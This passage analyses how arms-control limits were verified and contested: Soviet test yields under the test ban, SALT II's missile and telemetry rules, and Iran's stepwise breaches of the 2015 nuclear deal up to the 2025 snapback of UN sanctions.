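In 1987 a Defense Department official told the Senate that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this misleading. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, a 300-kiloton explosion has less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less. The chance that two such explosions would both measure that low is about 1 in 1,600, and for three it is about 1 in 64,000. A country planning a series of tests above the limit could not count on random error to hide them, and some of the tests would probably appear larger than they were.

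A consistent underestimate is more useful to a cheat than random error. If the Soviet Union had known that American analysts always underestimated its tests by a certain amount, it could have exceeded the limit by that amount every time. The known bias instead made Soviet tests look too large. An outside estimate of an AI model's training compute can also be biased in either direction.

A country can allow some margin above the limit before accusing another of a violation. The Office compared this to a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, where the police ignore a reading of 58.7 but give a ticket above 65. On the same scale, an estimate of 160 kilotons would not justify an accusation, and the United States would need an estimate of about 180 to 190 kilotons before concluding that a violation was likely.

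Such a margin protects against random scatter but would not have prevented a false accusation based on the wrong correction. With a correction of 0.2, the largest Soviet tests were estimated at about 355 kilotons. A margin wide enough to cover that error would also have allowed real explosions of more than twice the limit. A fixed margin also creates a new threshold. If both sides know that nobody will complain below 190 kilotons, an estimate of 195 will raise the same arguments about measurement that 155 would have raised before.

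### One or two slight breaches a year

The treaty also tolerated some explosions that actually exceeded 150 kilotons. Designers cannot predict the exact yield of a new device, so a test planned at 145 kilotons might produce 155. The two governments therefore agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation. Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could request consultations.

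This understanding made compliance with a bright-line limit partly a matter of judgement. It did not define "slight", and an outsider could hardly tell whether a breach was unintended. The Office of Technology Assessment recognised that a country might exploit it by deliberately running one or two tests slightly over the limit and, if caught, blaming an incorrect prediction.

Suppose a country carries out ten large tests a year, and actual yields vary around the planned yield with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. If it plans every test at 150 kilotons, about five a year will exceed the limit. To average only one breach a year, it must plan for about 133 kilotons. If the treaty had no tolerance and the country would accept only one breach in ten years, it would have to plan for about 122. The tolerance would therefore let a country that uses it honestly plan each test about 11 kilotons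 larger.

A dishonest country could plan one test a year at about 165 kilotons and keep the rest well below the limit. If Evernden and Marsh were right that even 175 kilotons brought no technical advantage, the country would gain very little. But the seismic record cannot show whether the Soviet Union did this. Its six largest tests at Semipalatinsk took place between 1979 and 1984, about one a year, and the P-wave estimates for them range from 140 to 176 kilotons. Six tests planned at 165 kilotons might have produced similar estimates. A tolerance this small does little harm if abused, and it lets an honest party admit an accident. But the other side cannot tell an accident from a deliberate breach unless its measurement error is smaller than the tolerance.

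### The joint experiment of 1988

To improve the measurements, the original treaty's protocol required each side to supply geological data and the yields of two past explosions from each distinct testing area, which the other side could use to calibrate its formula. But the protocol would take effect only on ratification, which the Senate delayed partly because it doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough. Many experts also questioned the value of Soviet figures that nobody could check.

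The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site itself with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable down a hole beside the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable and shortens its electrical length, and instruments on the surface record how fast it shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave. For yields above 50 kilotons, the administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, meaning that the true yield would nearly always lie within about 30 per cent of the estimate. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismology could do as well once the Soviet site had been calibrated, and that CORRTEX was a good way to calibrate it.

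In August 1988 Soviet scientists used this kind of method to measure an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The Soviet Union's consent was some evidence that it had complied. The Office had pointed out that spring that calibration would improve estimates of past tests as well as future ones, so a government that had been cheating would have had good reason to refuse.

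The two governments then negotiated a new protocol, and the treaty came into force on 11 December 1990. According to the Arms Control Association, verification now included measurements close to the explosion, seismic monitoring and on-site inspections. In 1989 Soviet scientists had published the yields of some earlier explosions at Semipalatinsk. A calibration based on those yields gives a magnitude of almost exactly 6.2 for a 150-kiloton explosion in one part of the site. The largest Soviet tests were therefore probably at the limit, and the finding of "likely" violation was probably wrong.

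### SALT II's 5 percent rule

The SALT II treaty of June 1979 limited American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers. The United States never ratified it, but for several years both governments said they would keep to its terms. American negotiators had wanted to slow improvements in missiles as well as growth in their number, and had first proposed banning all new types of intercontinental ballistic missile. The Soviet side refused, and the two sides agreed to allow each country one new type.

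The two countries then needed a way to tell a new missile from an improved old one. Under the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), a missile was new if it had a different number of stages or a different kind of fuel from existing ones. It was also new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent. Throw-weight is the weight of a missile's warheads, any decoys, and the devices that aim and release them.

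The treaty compared each missile with those that either side had flight-tested by 1 May 1979. This fixed date was a simple defence against salami tactics. Without it, a country could have enlarged a missile by 5 per cent three times, called each change a modification, and ended up with one almost 16 per cent larger than the original.

In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a missile that Americans called the SS-24 and declared it the one new type it was allowed. A few months later it began testing the SS-25, a truck-mounted missile with a single warhead. It called this a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. According to The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), the US arms control agency replied that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 per cent greater than the SS-13's. The Soviet chief of staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, answered that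 the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one.

Miller summed up this dispute in *SALT Shakers* (1985): "The treaty is clear; the evidence is not." The Soviet Union would not disclose the missiles' specifications, so the United States had to calculate them from what it observed and intercepted during test flights. American intelligence on the SS-13 was comparatively poor because the missile was old and the Soviet Union had deployed few.

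A rule based on a 5 per cent change needs accurate figures for both missiles. If each throw-weight is uncertain by 10 per cent and the errors are independent, the ratio between them is uncertain by about 14 per cent, nearly three times the permitted change. However, the Americans alleged a difference of 50 per cent. For the true difference to be only 5 per cent, they would have had to overestimate the SS-25 by, for example, 20 per cent and underestimate the SS-13 by 16 per cent. This is possible, but it requires two large errors that both exaggerate the difference. The American case was therefore stronger here than on nuclear tests.

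The White House also said that if the SS-25 was an existing type, it broke another rule, under which a single-warhead missile had to use at least half its throw-weight for the warhead. The rule kept countries from building single-warhead missiles with plenty of room for more warheads. Like the first charge, this one relied on the American estimate of the SS-25's throw-weight, so both were weaker if that estimate was too high.

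### A ban on encoding that "impedes" verification

SALT II also had a discretionary standard, and the two governments disputed it just as hard. During a test flight, a missile radios performance data to its engineers, usually on 40 to 60 channels. The other side listens in on these signals, called telemetry, and American analysts depended heavily on them to work out such things as throw-weight. The treaty allowed each side to encode its telemetry except when doing so "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the treaty".

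The negotiators left the standard vague because both governments wanted to keep the right to encode some data, and because a list of channels that had to stay open would have shown the Soviet Union which signals the United States could intercept and found useful. The subject was so secret that for several years American negotiators were not allowed to raise it, until a Soviet negotiator did. They later conceded that deciding when encoding went too far was a "judgment call".

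Around 1981 the Soviet Union began encoding much more of its telemetry. Both sides accepted that it was doing so but disagreed about whether this impeded verification. Miller observed that the treaty left each superpower to decide whether the other was impeding verification. The Reagan administration declared a violation. The Soviet Union said it had stayed within the rules and asked for more specific charges. A detailed answer could have revealed the intelligence secrets that the vague wording protected.

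The two disputes were connected because, according to American officials, the encoding was heaviest in tests of the SS-25 and hid data they needed to apply the 5 per cent rule. A country under a numerical limit can sometimes make the other side's measurements worse, and a standard like SALT II's is meant to prevent that. Such a standard would be hard to replace with a number. If the treaty had allowed each side to encode 20 channels, the Soviet Union could have chosen the 20 that mattered most.

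The two governments could raise such questions in the Standing Consultative Commission. In the mid-1970s, when the United States suspected that the Soviet Union was building forbidden missile silos, the Soviet Union settled the matter by supplying information showing that the silos did not contain missiles. It could have done the same with the dimensions and weights of the SS-13 and SS-25. No single fact would have settled the argument over encoding, but the two sides could have worked out what was acceptable test by test, and the Soviet Union could have encoded less in future. However, the Soviet Union refused to discuss SALT II complaints in the commission because the United States had not ratified the treaty. Ralph Earle, who had led the American negotiating team, told The Washington Post that he thought the Soviet Union had increased its encoding once it was clear that the United States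 would not ratify.

In June 1985 Reagan said that the Soviet Union could not undo the SS-25 violation, and reserved the right to build a second new type of American missile in response. The Soviet news agency Tass replied that there was no second new Soviet type, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. By June 1986 the Soviet Union had deployed 72 SS-25s, according to the American defence secretary. Reagan had by then announced that the United States would no longer keep to SALT II's numerical limits, citing both the SS-25 and the encoding.

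## Iran's steps past the nuclear deal's limits, 2016 to 2025

In the 1980s the United States had to estimate Soviet explosions and missiles from a distance. In Iran after January 2016, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measured the uranium on site, and Iran usually announced a breach before the inspectors reported it. The governments therefore argued mainly about whether Iran had a right to exceed the limits and what it hoped to gain, and rarely about the measurements.

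Iran had accepted the limits in July 2015, in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In return, those countries agreed to lift their nuclear-related sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the deal and includes its text.

### What the limits protected

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent.

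Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the time to build the bomb itself. Iran's breakout time was two to three months before the deal, and the negotiators set the limits so that it would rise to about a year.

The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, published the technical part of the deal as *Annex I*. Its main limits were these:

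| Subject | Limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of hexafluoride, for 15 years | Keep Iran short of partly enriched material for a bomb |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent, for 15 years | Leave much of the enrichment work still to do |
| Centrifuges | 5,060 of the oldest type, the IR-1, at Natanz for 10 years; newer types only for small-scale research | Make that work slow |
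| Fordow | No enrichment for 15 years | Keep enrichment out of a plant inside a mountain, which is hard to bomb |
| Heavy water | 130 tonnes, falling to 90 once a redesigned reactor was running | Restrict the plutonium route |

The 300 kg included the fluorine in the gas. The uranium alone weighed 202.8 kg, and only 7.4 kg of that was uranium-235. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 25 kg of uranium-235, so Iran would have had to get most of that by enriching natural uranium.

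The annex worded the heavy-water limit less strictly than the others. Iran's uranium stock was to be "no more than" 300 kg, but its heavy-water needs were "estimated to be" 130 tonnes, and Iran had to make any excess available for export. It could argue that a surplus waiting for a buyer was not a breach.

### Small excesses and exemptions in 2016

Iran's stock of heavy water exceeded 130 tonnes twice in the first year, according to Rauf's *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran*. On 17 February 2016, a month after the limits took effect, Iran had 130.9 tonnes. A week later it shipped 20 tonnes abroad. On 8 November it had 130.1 tonnes, and the next day it told the IAEA that it planned to export another 5 tonnes. A US State Department spokesman said that Iran had made no effort to hide the excess.

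These amounts had almost no military value. Heavy water is useful in a reactor that makes plutonium, but Iran had removed the core vessel of its unfinished reactor at Arak and filled it with concrete. Iran was producing about 25 tonnes of heavy water a year at the time, so the first excess was about two weeks' output and the second was less than two days'.

Iran had difficulty staying within the 130-tonne limit on heavy water because it had few buyers. The United States bought 32 tonnes for $8.6 million to help. The Joint Commission, a body of all the parties to the deal, including Iran, also let Iran send heavy water to Oman before it had found a buyer. The Jordan Times put the amount at 50 tonnes. Iran still controlled this water, but it no longer counted towards the limit.

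Albright and Stricker reported in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (2016) that the Commission had also agreed, in secret, not to count low-enriched uranium in solid waste, liquid waste and sludge. It had exempted some uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent that it judged unrecoverable, and had let Iran keep 19 oversized hot cells, which are shielded chambers for handling radioactive material. An official told them that without these decisions, some of Iran's facilities would not have complied when the limits took effect.

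The White House rejected the report, according to The Jerusalem Post's *White House slams report of secret Iran deal exemptions*. But The Weekly Standard's *UN Agency Publishes Secret Iran Deal Docs on Exemptions Obama Admin Dismissed* reported that the IAEA published the decisions almost a year after the Commission made them.

The annex expressly allowed larger hot cells if the Commission approved them, but it had no such clause for uranium left in old waste. Albright and Stricker warned that a country rushing to build a bomb might recover that uranium despite the effort. Sludge is a poor starting point for a rapid breakout, though, and delaying the whole deal over it would have been a serious loss. Secrecy was the more serious fault, because the limit stayed at 300 kg while the Commission changed what counted towards it, and outsiders could not tell how much enriched uranium Iran had.

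### The steps after May 2019

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year. On 8 May 2019, it gave the remaining parties 60 days to provide sanctions relief, after which it would stop observing some of its commitments (Mairson 2019, *The Step-by-Step Unravelling of the Iran Nuclear Deal*). Five days earlier, the United States had ended the waivers that let foreign companies take Iran's surplus uranium and heavy water. This made it harder for Iran to stay within the stock limit. Iran could still have diluted the surplus or enriched less, but it quadrupled production instead.

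The table follows a chronology from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). The later stock figures come from *Iran Boosts Enriched Uranium Stockpile* (Masterson, 2020), *Iran Continues to Stockpile Uranium* (Davenport, 2020), and a letter that France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) sent to the UN in August 2025 (E3, 2025). The table gives stocks by weight of uranium, so the 300 kg limit appears as 202.8 kg.

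| Date | Step | Limit | Amount reached | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Stock exceeds the limit | 202.8 kg | 372 kg by November | About 12 months |
| 8 July 2019 | Higher enrichment | 3.67% | 4.5% | At least 12 months |
| 25 September 2019 | Advanced centrifuges added for enrichment | Small-scale research only | 20 IR-4s and 20 IR-6s; 60 IR-6s by November | Shorter, no figure given |
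| 7 November 2019 | Enrichment at Fordow | None | 696 IR-1s; 1,044 by March 2020 | About 8 months (calculated below) |
| 16 November 2019 | Heavy water exceeds the limit | 130 tonnes | 131.5 tonnes | Not affected |
| 5 January 2020 | Iran announces the end of all operational limits | All of the above | Stock of 1,021 kg in March, 1,571 kg in June | 3 to 4 months by June |
| November 2020 | Stock keeps growing | 202.8 kg | 2,443 kg | About 3 months |
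| **27 November 2020** | **Assassins kill the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh** | | | |
| 4 January 2021 | 20 per cent enrichment at Fordow | 3.67%, and none at Fordow | 20% | About 3 months |
| 10 February 2021 | IAEA confirms production of uranium metal | None | 3.6 g | Not affected |
| 23 February 2021 | Iran ends wider inspections | Inspectors may visit undeclared sites | Access suspended | Not affected |
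| 16 April 2021 | 60 per cent enrichment | 3.67% | 60% | About 12 days by February 2023 |
| May 2025 | Stock at the IAEA's last report before the E3 letter | 202.8 kg | About 8,400 kg as hexafluoride, including over 400 kg at 60% | Probably less than a week |

The last two breakout estimates come from the US government. Colin Kahl, a Pentagon official, gave Congress the 12-day figure, and the Defense Intelligence Agency published the 2025 estimate.

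In 2019 Iran took a new step roughly every two months. Iran's January 2020 announcement sounded like the end of the deal, but the IAEA's director said in March and June that he had seen no change in Iran's conduct as a result. Iran kept adding to its stock without breaching further limits. It installed no extra IR-1s at Natanz, let inspectors continue their work, and by September had brought its heavy water back to just under 130 tonnes.

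USIP's *Iran's Growing Stockpiles of Enriched Uranium* cites the slower growth of the stock that autumn as a sign of restraint, but the lull in new kinds of breach is better evidence. The stock grew by 534 kg between the June and September reports and by 338 kg between the September and November reports, but the second interval was shorter, so the daily rate fell by only about 15 per cent.

Iran moved faster after Fakhrizadeh was killed. Within days its parliament passed a bill demanding 20 per cent enrichment, and the government told the IAEA that it would quadruple the number of IR-2m centrifuges, another advanced type, at Natanz. Between January and April 2021 Iran went from 4.5 to 60 per cent enrichment, made uranium metal and cut back inspections. It announced the move to 60 per cent two days after an explosion at Natanz, which it blamed on Israel. The killing may not explain the whole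 change, because a new American president was about to take office and Iran had reason to build leverage before talks. But parliament was now forcing steps that the government had previously been able to time itself.

### How much work was left at each level

Uranium enriched to 20 per cent needs only about a tenth of the total work of enriching natural uranium to 90 per cent. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of the unwanted uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and most of the effort goes into removing the first hundred or so. At 3.67 per cent, 26 remain, and at 20 per cent, only 4.

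Engineers measure this effort in separative work units. Let *f*, *p* and *w* be the shares of uranium-235 in the starting material, the product and the waste. Making 1 kg of product takes *F* kg of starting material and *S* units of work:

*F* = (*p* − *w*) / (*f* − *w*)

*S* = *V*(*p*) + (*F* − 1)*V*(*w*) − *F* × *V*(*f*)

where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

Suppose the product is 90 per cent uranium-235 and the waste 0.3 per cent. Starting from natural uranium, each kilogram takes 193 units. Starting from 20 per cent, *F* is 0.897/0.197, or 4.55 kg, and

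*S* = 1.76 + 3.55 × 5.77 − 4.55 × 0.83 = about 18.5 units

So 90 per cent of the work is done by the time uranium reaches 20 per cent. The next table applies the method to one bomb, which needs 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. It assumes that Iran uses the 6,104 IR-1s at Natanz and Fordow, and that each does 0.85 units of work a year.

| Starting level | Share of work already done | Uranium needed for one bomb | Time left |
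|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 0% | 6,060 kg | 377 days |
| 3.67% | 64% | 740 kg | 135 days |
| 4.5% | 69% | 590 kg | 117 days |
| 20% | 90% | 126 kg | 36 days |
| 60% | 98% | 42 kg | 9 days |

The times exclude any delay in rearranging the centrifuges and apply only once Iran has the full amount in the third column. A country in a hurry would also leave more uranium-235 in the waste. If the waste from the last stage is 20 per cent uranium-235, the share of work already done at 60 per cent enrichment rises to 99 per cent, but the country needs more starting material.

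The result for 4.5 per cent is close to the expert estimate Davenport reported in June 2020, which was three to four months with the same 6,104 machines. The method also gives just over 12 months at the deal's limits (the permitted stock and 5,060 machines) and about 8 months for November 2019.

Among Iran's first steps, using Fordow's centrifuges cut the breakout time by about two months, and building up enough 3.67 per cent uranium for a bomb cut it by nearly six more. Raising enrichment from 3.67 to 4.5 per cent cut it by only 18 days. The stockpile had the largest effect, although Iran needed only one announcement to abandon that limit and then let the excess grow day by day.

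The move to 20 per cent was far more serious than the move to 4.5 per cent because it removed more than two-thirds of the remaining enrichment work. The move to 60 per cent removed three-quarters of what was left. Even these steps mattered little at first, when Iran had only small amounts of uranium at the new level. They became dangerous as its stockpile approached 126 kg at 20 per cent or 42 kg at 60 per cent.

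The total weight of Iran's enriched uranium was a poor guide to the danger. In June 2020 Iran had nearly eight times the permitted weight, but Davenport noted that 483 kg of it was enriched to only about 2 per cent and hardly affected Iran's ability to make a bomb. In 2025 the uranium enriched to 60 per cent made up about a twentieth of the total weight but was by far the most dangerous part.

### Iran's claim to a remedy

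Iran denied that it was violating the deal. Its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, called the steps "remedial" and relied on paragraph 36. Under that paragraph, a party that thought another was not meeting its commitments could complain to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve the matter. Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both could then take another 15 days, and the Commission had up to 5 more to consider the board's opinion. If the complaining party was still dissatisfied and judged the problem to be "significant non-performance", it could stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part".

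Paragraph 26 supported the same argument. In it, the United States agreed not to reimpose the sanctions it had lifted, subject to the dispute process. It also recorded Iran's statement that it would treat the return of those sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments in whole or in part.

If Iran was entitled to use these paragraphs, it could lawfully do so in small steps. Paragraph 36 set no limit on how much of its commitments a party could stop performing, and it did not require a proportionate response. The complaining party also decided for itself whether the other party's failure was significant.

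The E3 rejected the argument. In their *Joint statement by the Foreign Ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom* (2020), they regretted the American withdrawal but said that Iran had never triggered the dispute process and had "no legal grounds" to stop implementing the deal. The E3 (2021) found "no credible civil justification" for the move to 20 per cent and called it a clear violation. In their 2025 letter, they accepted that Iran had activated the process in July 2020, but noted that it had begun abandoning its commitments more than a year earlier. The other parties had never recognised any earlier attempt to activate it.

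Zarif maintained that Iran had exhausted its other options before acting, so the two sides disagreed partly about what counted as starting the dispute process. The deal's text supports the E3 on one point, because paragraph 26 records what Iran said it would do but not any agreement by the others. The deal also makes the American sanctions subject to the dispute process, so Iran could not easily use paragraph 26 to avoid paragraph 36.

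Iran had a better case that it had not received the benefits it was owed. The E3 said that they had lifted their sanctions as required and had gone further by creating INSTEX, a channel for trade that avoided American penalties. But European companies left Iran, and INSTEX began with credit of only several million euros. Paragraph 33 committed the parties to agree on steps to ensure Iran's access to trade, technology, finance and energy. The Europeans had not delivered that access, though they had a good defence if the paragraph required them only to try. After the Joint Commission met in February 2020, its chair, Josep Borrell, said participants had acknowledged that American sanctions kept Iran from getting the deal's full benefits. They also expressed serious concern about Iran's own conduct.

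### Whether these were salami tactics

Even if the E3 were right about the law, Iran may have breached the deal as a bargaining tactic. Its early steps resemble Schelling's example of a child who gradually wades into the water. Each step was limited, and USIP judged that none posed an immediate threat on its own. A military response to 4.5 per cent enrichment, or to 1.5 tonnes of surplus heavy water, would have looked absurdly disproportionate.

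But Iran made clear that more steps would follow, whereas in Maass's model small steps work best when the rival has little fear of further ones. Iran set deadlines, threatened 20 per cent enrichment and said what would make it stop. It wanted the Europeans to expect worse because that gave it leverage. A deputy foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said openly that the steps had "political strategic significance". The American ambassador to the IAEA described the same strategy in hostile terms, calling the steps "transparent attempts at extortion".

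Iran's actions up to November 2020 are mostly consistent with bargaining. Iran let inspectors stay, chose several steps of little military value and paused when a new American president might bring back the deal. It also announced each breach, which a government trying to move towards a bomb unnoticed would have had little reason to do.

Later events fit the bargaining explanation less well. The E3 say that Iran refused two viable packages in March and August 2022. Iran had wanted guarantees against another American withdrawal, so its refusal does not prove that it had stopped bargaining. But it kept enriching to 60 per cent for years without getting the relief it had asked for, and each year it had more to give up. By then the capability was valuable to Iran even without relief in return.

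Iran's claim that every step was reversible was also only partly true. It could dilute surplus uranium within days or weeks, and in April 2021 its nuclear chief estimated that undoing all the breaches would take two to three months. But the E3 had warned in November 2020 that research on advanced centrifuges had irreversible consequences. Iran would still know how to run the machines after putting them back into storage. It also could not fill the gaps in past monitoring, and by 2025 the IAEA had lost track of parts of the programme.

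In 2019 the Trump administration began to say that any reduction in Iran's one-year breakout time was unacceptable, according to Brewer and Nephew in *The new red line on Iran will fail*. This red line counted Iran's steps cumulatively, since uranium, centrifuges and enrichment level all affect breakout time. Within about a year the estimate had fallen to three or four months, and the United States had responded with more sanctions but had not attacked the nuclear sites. Breakout time is an estimate that depends on assumptions, and it fell gradually, so there was no particular day when Washington had to act.

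The most dangerous growth in Iran's uranium stockpile came after April 2021, when Iran had already broken every main limit on enrichment. By May 2025 it held more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for eight or nine bombs. Each bomb requires 42 to 49 kg, depending on how much uranium-235 is left in the waste. Each extra kilogram enlarged an existing breach, and the deal set no higher limit, such as 40 kg at 60 per cent, at which the other parties had agreed to respond.

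## Who declared Iran in breach, and when

However much uranium Iran enriched, UN sanctions could return only if another party to the 2015 nuclear deal told the Security Council that it believed Iran was in "significant non-performance", a phrase that neither the deal nor resolution 2231 defined. Iran began deliberately breaching the deal in July 2019, but Britain, France and Germany (the E3) did not give notice until 28 August 2025. Sanctions returned on 28 September, more than six years after the first deliberate breach.

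The IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors could separately find Iran in "non-compliance" with its inspection agreement. "Non-compliance" is another term without a definition. The Board made that finding in June 2025 but waited until September 2026 to report it to the Security Council.

### How one government could restore the sanctions

A complaint began in the Joint Commission, and the whole dispute process could take up to 35 days. The Commission and the foreign ministers could extend their time limits only if every participant agreed. Either side could ask for a non-binding opinion from an advisory board, which had one member from each side and a third who was independent.

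A government that was still dissatisfied could go to the Security Council. In resolution 2231, the UN Security Council had fixed what would follow:

1. A state participating in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is significant non-performance.
2. Any Council member may submit a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within 10 days, the Council's president must submit one.
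3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notice.
4. If the Council adopts the draft, the sanctions stay lifted. Otherwise, all six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day.

The Council ordinarily needs nine votes out of 15 to impose sanctions, with no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Under that rule, Russia or China could have protected Iran by voting no. Under resolution 2231, the Council instead voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia and China could vote yes, but a Western permanent member could veto the draft. The Council could also "decide otherwise" and stop the sanctions returning, but a permanent member could veto that decision too.

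France or the United Kingdom could therefore restore the sanctions on its own, by giving notice and then vetoing the draft. Germany could give notice but had no veto. The EU coordinated the Joint Commission but could not give notice because it was not a state. Iran could also complain in the Commission, but taking its complaint to the Council would only have put its own sanctions relief at risk.

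The other members did not have to agree that the breach was significant. They promised to consider the views of the states involved and any opinion from the advisory board, but the procedure depended on what the complaining state believed. That state could also stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the issue was resolved.

A dissatisfied party could suspend just some of its own commitments, but the UN penalty, snapback, could only restore all six UN resolutions together. These prohibited uranium enrichment in Iran and restricted its arms trade, finance and shipping. The only leniency was for companies, since the sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that complied with the deal.

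### Why the E3 opened a dispute and then let it run

The E3 referred Iran to the Joint Commission on 14 January 2020, nine days after Iran announced that it would no longer observe any operational limits. If they had kept to the timetable, the dispute process would have ended by 18 February and the sanctions could have returned on 20 March.

The E3 did not want to get that far. Their *Joint statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2020) called preserving the deal their "overarching objective" and dissociated the three countries from the American campaign of "maximum pressure". Ten days later the Commission's coordinator, Borrell (2020), announced in *Statement by High Representative Josep Borrell following consultations with JCPOA participants* (JCPOA is the deal's official abbreviation) that all the participants wanted more time and that the timeline was "therefore extended". In Tehran on 4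 February he said that the E3 had agreed to "continuously postponing the dates and time limits", as Davenport (2020) reported in *Europe Seeks to Avoid UN Iran Sanctions*. When Iran lodged its own complaint against the E3 that July, Borrell (2020) again reported agreement that more time was needed, so two disputes were now open without a deadline.

The E3 had several reasons to delay in early 2020. Iran had threatened to leave both the deal and the NPT if its case went to the Security Council. It was still allowing the wider inspections that the deal required, and the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said that these would always give prompt warning of anything concerning. The United States had a presidential election in November, and every Democratic candidate intended to rejoin the deal. Davenport also mentioned the danger that, if the time limits expired, the Trump administration could press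 one of the E3 to go to the Council. It had reportedly threatened tariffs on European car parts to make them open the dispute.

After Joe Biden won the election, talks to restore the deal ran from April 2021 until February 2022. Triggering snapback during the talks would almost certainly have ended them. Iran then refused the compromise texts of March and August 2022, but the E3 did not give notice for another three years.

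The all-or-nothing penalty probably encouraged this, although the E3 did not give it as a reason. Restoring every UN sanction over 4.5 per cent enrichment would have used up their strongest threat on a minor breach, before Iran reached 60 per cent. The same reasoning applied later, because Iran always had a worse step left to take, such as enriching to 90 per cent or leaving the NPT.

In October 2023 the E3 did impose one smaller penalty for Iran's breaches by keeping some remaining national sanctions they were due to lift. This was closer in scale to Iran's own steps, but it came more than four years after the first of them and gave Iran and Russia a new grievance.

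### The American attempt of August 2020

The United States tried to use snapback long before the E3 did. It sent its own letter to the Security Council on 20 August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. The E3 had warned in June that they would not support a unilateral attempt (E3), although they shared the American concern that a UN embargo on conventional arms sales to Iran would end that October.

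The text of resolution 2231 gave the American claim some support, because paragraph 10 names the United States among the "JCPOA participants" and nobody had amended it after the withdrawal. But paragraph 11 gives the right of notice to a "participant State", and President Trump had announced in May 2018 that the United States was ending its participation. The E3 (2020) concluded that the notice was "incapable of having legal effect".

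Thirteen of the 15 Council members wrote to oppose the American move, leaving only the Dominican Republic on the American side, according to Security Council Report's *Status Update since our August Forecast* (2020). Security Council Report is an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. When Russia asked the Council's president, Indonesia's ambassador, what he would do next, he answered that he could take no further action without consensus.

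The E3 also said that Iran was in breach, but the American notice changed nothing at the UN. Snapback was automatic only after other governments accepted the notice as valid, and resolution 2231 did not specify who should decide whether it was.

### Notice seven weeks before the deadline

Resolution 2231 and its snapback mechanism were due to expire on 18 October 2025. After that, Russia or China could have vetoed any new sanctions. The E3 therefore had to give notice by about 17 September. They chose the end of August so that the process would finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025).

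In July the E3 had offered to extend the resolution, including snapback, for a limited time if Iran resumed negotiations, let the IAEA back into its nuclear sites and addressed concerns about its highly enriched uranium. The E3 judged that Iran had not satisfactorily met these conditions (*Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers*, 2025). On 28 August the three governments notified the Council, each "acting individually in our national capacity" (E3 (2025)).

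On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to keep the sanctions lifted. According to the E3's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025), nine members voted against. That left too few votes for the draft to pass even without a veto. China and Russia proposed their own six-month extension, with no demands on Iran. Their first version would also have suspended Council discussion of how the deal was being carried out, and Western members objected that this would block snapback. China and Russia removed that clause, but the Council rejected the extension on 26 September.

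The E3 put Iran's uranium stock at more than 40 times the limit, and hardly anyone argued that the breaches were too small to be significant. Iran, Russia and China objected instead to who was complaining and how.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that the E3 had lost their status as participants through "flagrant violations" of their commitments. The E3 had told the United States in 2020 that a state could lose this status, which gave his argument some support. But the United States had announced its withdrawal, while the E3 had stayed in the deal and attended its meetings. If a breach alone ended participation, Iran would have lost its status in 2019.

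Russia objected mainly on procedural grounds. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Letter dated 29 August 2025* (2025) maintained that the Joint Commission had never met to consider the E3's complaint of January 2020, and that the E3 had therefore skipped a compulsory stage. Borrell's statement of 24 January 2020 is strong evidence against part of this, because he wrote that the E3's letter had triggered the dispute process. But he also recorded "differences on modalities", and the participants postponed the process indefinitely without formally completing it. Under the deal, a complaining party is expected to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the process. Resolution 2231, however, only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures, and a notice requires only a participant's belief that there has been significant non-performance. The E3 had the better argument because the sanctions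 returned under the resolution.

France, Germany and the UK were less convincing when they claimed to have kept all their own commitments, because in October 2023 they had retained sanctions that the deal required them to lift. Paragraph 36 of the deal might have excused this, but only if they had exhausted the dispute process first.

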